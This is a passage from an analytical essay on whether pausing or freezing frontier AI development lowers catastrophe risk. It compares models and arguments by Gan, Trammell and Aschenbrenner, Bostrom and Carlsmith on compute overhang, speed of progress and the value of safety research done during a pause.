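Slowing down throughout the climb, without learning anything, is worse than stopping early. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of a company's compute. This rule stretches the climb from 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their research with models 21 months out of date raises the probability by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time falls late in the climb, when the models are most dangerous.

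In the model, a pause that produces no new knowledge reduces risk only because unused compute builds up and lets developers move through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that overhang makes a pause more dangerous. If the freeze also stops compute from growing, developers advance at the old speed afterwards and the delay has only downsides.

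### When speed itself adds danger

I doubt many people would feel safer after hearing that AI will pass through its most dangerous stage in weeks.

Gan's result depends on the assumption that the hazard during each step is proportional to speed. If developers move twice as fast, the danger per month doubles but the step takes half as long, so the total danger doesn't change.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, allow for other possibilities. In their model, danger per month is proportional to speed raised to an exponent, ζ. The danger of crossing a given level is therefore proportional to

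speed^(ζ − 1).

If the exponent ζ is 1, the speed of progress doesn't change the danger of each level. Faster progress reduces that danger if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1. For example, if ζ is 2, tripling the speed triples the danger of each level.

Adding this exponent to the step hazard in Gan's scenario shows how much the probability of catastrophe depends on it. Of these cases, Gan publishes only the 12-month pause with an exponent of 1, but the others follow from the scenario's values. Each entry is the probability of catastrophe after a pause at the start during which nothing is learned, compared with 75 per cent without a pause.

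| Length of pause | Compute frozen too | Compute grows, ζ = 1 | Compute grows, ζ = 1.5 | Compute grows, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 76% | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| 60 months | 78% | 59% | 94% | Over 99% |

After a one-year pause, the exponent has to exceed about 1.6 before the pause does harm. After a five-year pause, about 1.2 is enough, because developers go through the whole climb in about a month. The five-year figures are probably as exaggerated as the one-month climb they rest on. But the longer compute accumulates, the lower the exponent at which faster progress makes a pause harmful rather than just useless. This is the main worry about overhang, and it largely disappears if the freeze covers compute.

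Nobody has measured the exponent for AI, but there are good reasons to expect it to be above 1 at very high speeds. People need time to notice that a model is misbehaving, work out why and correct the next one, and governments need time to meet. If five new generations of models arrive in a month, companies may train the fifth before anyone finds a fault in the first. On the other hand, some precautions cover several risky experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is testing wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same whether it protects a city against one laboratory or many.

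No one has measured Gan's other inputs either. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the even split between state and step hazard. The scenario also puts three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range and assumes that the danger ends once capability reaches the top of that range. Gan cites much lower estimates of the overall risk, including medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. If the risk without a pause were 10 per cent, the one-year pause in which researchers learn nothing would lower it by only about 1.2 percentage points.

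### What safety research has to achieve

A pause rarely has to teach people much to be worthwhile. In Gan's model, another month of waiting reduces risk if

protection gained in the month × hazard still ahead > hazard of waiting.

This condition applies when developers resume at their old speed, as they would after a freeze on both chips and research that left no stockpile. At the start of the climb, the remaining hazard is 1.386 and the hazard of waiting is 0.00235 a month. To offset the hazard of waiting, safety research needs to remove only about 0.17 per cent of the remaining hazard each month, compared with the 8.3 per cent assumed in Gan's scenario.

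That assumption is generous for a long freeze. If research removed 8.3 per cent of the remaining danger every month, more than 99 per cent of the original danger would be gone after five years, but researchers would almost certainly run out of useful things to study on frozen models well before then.

The more important question is whether knowledge gained from weak models still protects people from strong ones. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause during which a company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety research. Afterwards the company deliberately follows its old schedule, a year late. If all the knowledge remains useful, a pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If half the knowledge loses its value as models get stronger, the probability falls only to about 31 per cent.

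If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at the start. Choosing the better date reduces the risk much less than pausing at all does.

In one of Gan's cases, a company pauses for 12 months from month 1.5, does safety research, and then uses its larger stock of compute to catch up. The risk ends at 20 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the company that kept to its old pace, though some of the difference may come from the later start. Catching up fast cancels a small part of the pause's benefit, but Gan again assumes that speed itself adds no danger.

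In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause makes the climb afterwards 6.8 months shorter. The rebound therefore leaves researchers knowing less only if a month of work during the pause teaches them less than 57 per cent as much as a month during the climb. For a 60-month pause, the threshold is 28 per cent. Even if a ten-year freeze ended in an instant jump through the entire range, the ten years of research would make up for the lost 18 months if each month taught researchers 15 per cent as much as a month of the climb.

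These percentages assume that knowledge accumulates, which may be wrong. Some problems might appear only in strong models, so no amount of work on weak ones would reveal them. One of Plan A's authors imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer. Safety researchers might have spent years on the systems of that time and then discarded most of the work.

### The danger of standing still

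Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology as a whole, and their conclusion seems to count against any freeze. In their basic model, the danger of human extinction, or an equally permanent disaster, depends on the level of technology. If today's technology carries any danger, a world that stays at today's level forever will eventually have such a catastrophe. Moving faster through the same levels means spending less time at each, so it either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

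They add that growth makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Danger can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. If society chooses its safety policy well and is already spending on safety, growing faster reduces the danger from new technology as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1).

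Here β measures how sharply danger falls when people give up consumption, and γ, which is greater than 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If both equal 2, speeding up reduces danger for any ζ below 3. This limit is probably too high, because the model assumes that one safety measure protects against all the experiments running at once.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high. They allow, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. It stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

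Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly against permanent stagnation. In their model, a temporary freeze on AI does much less harm. In one example, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year when technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead, and the leap raises the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent. If the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year wait would add about one percentage point of risk. A freeze that reduced the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would roughly offset that.

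The result also concerns growth in all technologies together, whereas a freeze on chips and AI research would hold back one field while vaccines, disease monitoring and other protective technologies advanced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their basic result doesn't cover such cases, and they give an example in which it fails. In the example, danger equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of how technology grows. Civilisation has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever if technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, but catastrophe is certain if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

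The disagreement is therefore partly about what makes people safer. A freeze delays safety if it comes mainly from growing richer and more advanced, but buys useful time if safety depends on research and institutions that need years to develop. The assumption of good policy is also hardest to believe after a freeze collapses, when frightened governments may be cutting corners to get ahead of each other.

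### Waiting early or waiting late

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people should usually move quickly towards highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only the interests of people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day. That would be about 620 million deaths over a ten-year freeze, though nobody knows how many of them advanced AI could have prevented.

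In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and cures ageing. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. But waiting can be better still if safety research is reducing x. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, and is longer when the initial risk is very high and falls slowly. If safety research makes very fast progress, people don't need to wait long. If it makes almost none, waiting gains them little.

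He favors a late freeze because he expects safety research to progress fastest once the dangerous system exists. Before then, researchers can study only its predecessors, and he expects moderate progress. Once they have the real system, he expects several weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. If a freeze started years before the system existed, most of it would fall in the less productive period.

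On this view, a collapsed freeze makes matters worse only if it leaves the race faster or more hostile than it would have been. That could be especially harmful, because the months just after the system appears are the ones worth protecting. Rivals racing each other would find it hard to stop then, whether or not a freeze had interrupted the race.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters, push work underground or into the military, or become permanent. It could also create an overhang, which would give the world no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware. A freeze on both chips and research would largely avoid an overhang, but it would still leave people without experience of the intermediate systems.

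The answer depends heavily on whose interests count. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk but set that analysis aside. If future generations count as well, a ten-year delay is a small loss compared with losing everything that might follow. Concern for people alive now doesn't always favour speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent.

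### What people do with the time

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) starts from the premise that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by holding AI back, refusing to do so in those cases amounts to a plan to die. Carlsmith therefore wants governments to build the means now to hold AI back, so that they can use them if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

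The essay is less confident about restraint in practice. Like Forethought, Carlsmith thinks algorithms are harder to control than compute, which could limit how long an agreement lasts. Carlsmith also distinguishes halting progress from continuing safety research during the halt and from approving the next step once it is safe. Officials could begin with the halt alone, but if it only partly stops progress, they will soon need to work out how to do the other two.

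Carlsmith counts overhangs among the ways restraint could do more harm than good, but he worries most about international schemes that concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A freeze could therefore turn out badly even if progress afterwards were slow.

How much a freeze achieves depends on what its rules allow. Under MIRI's draft, safety researchers could keep studying existing models, which is useful if their findings apply to later ones. Governments could use the time to train inspectors, agree on how to test models and practise responding to accidents. These institutions may carry over better than technical results because they don't depend on one design of AI. But if the freeze collapsed because of distrust, international inspection might collapse too, just when it was needed, leaving only what each country had built at home.

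If people do nothing with the time a freeze gains, they still get those years. They then face much the same danger later, perhaps with AI progressing faster.

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future if the world carries out the ten-year plan well, 50 per cent with a crude ten-year slowdown, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. The crude version relies on strict compute caps and makes no exception for safety research. The author also thinks that five years spent well could reduce the risk far more than ten years at a low level of capability, and that a badly run pause could leave the world worse off than before.

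These are personal estimates by someone who helped write the plan, not results from a model or data set. The 95 per cent also assumes that everything goes as it does in the scenario. If half of all deals collapsed, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate, and every collapse ended in disaster, the overall chance of a great future would be 47.5 per cent, still more than double the figure for no slowdown. Someone who puts the chance without a slowdown at 80 per cent would conclude from the same calculation that a slowdown makes a great future less likely.
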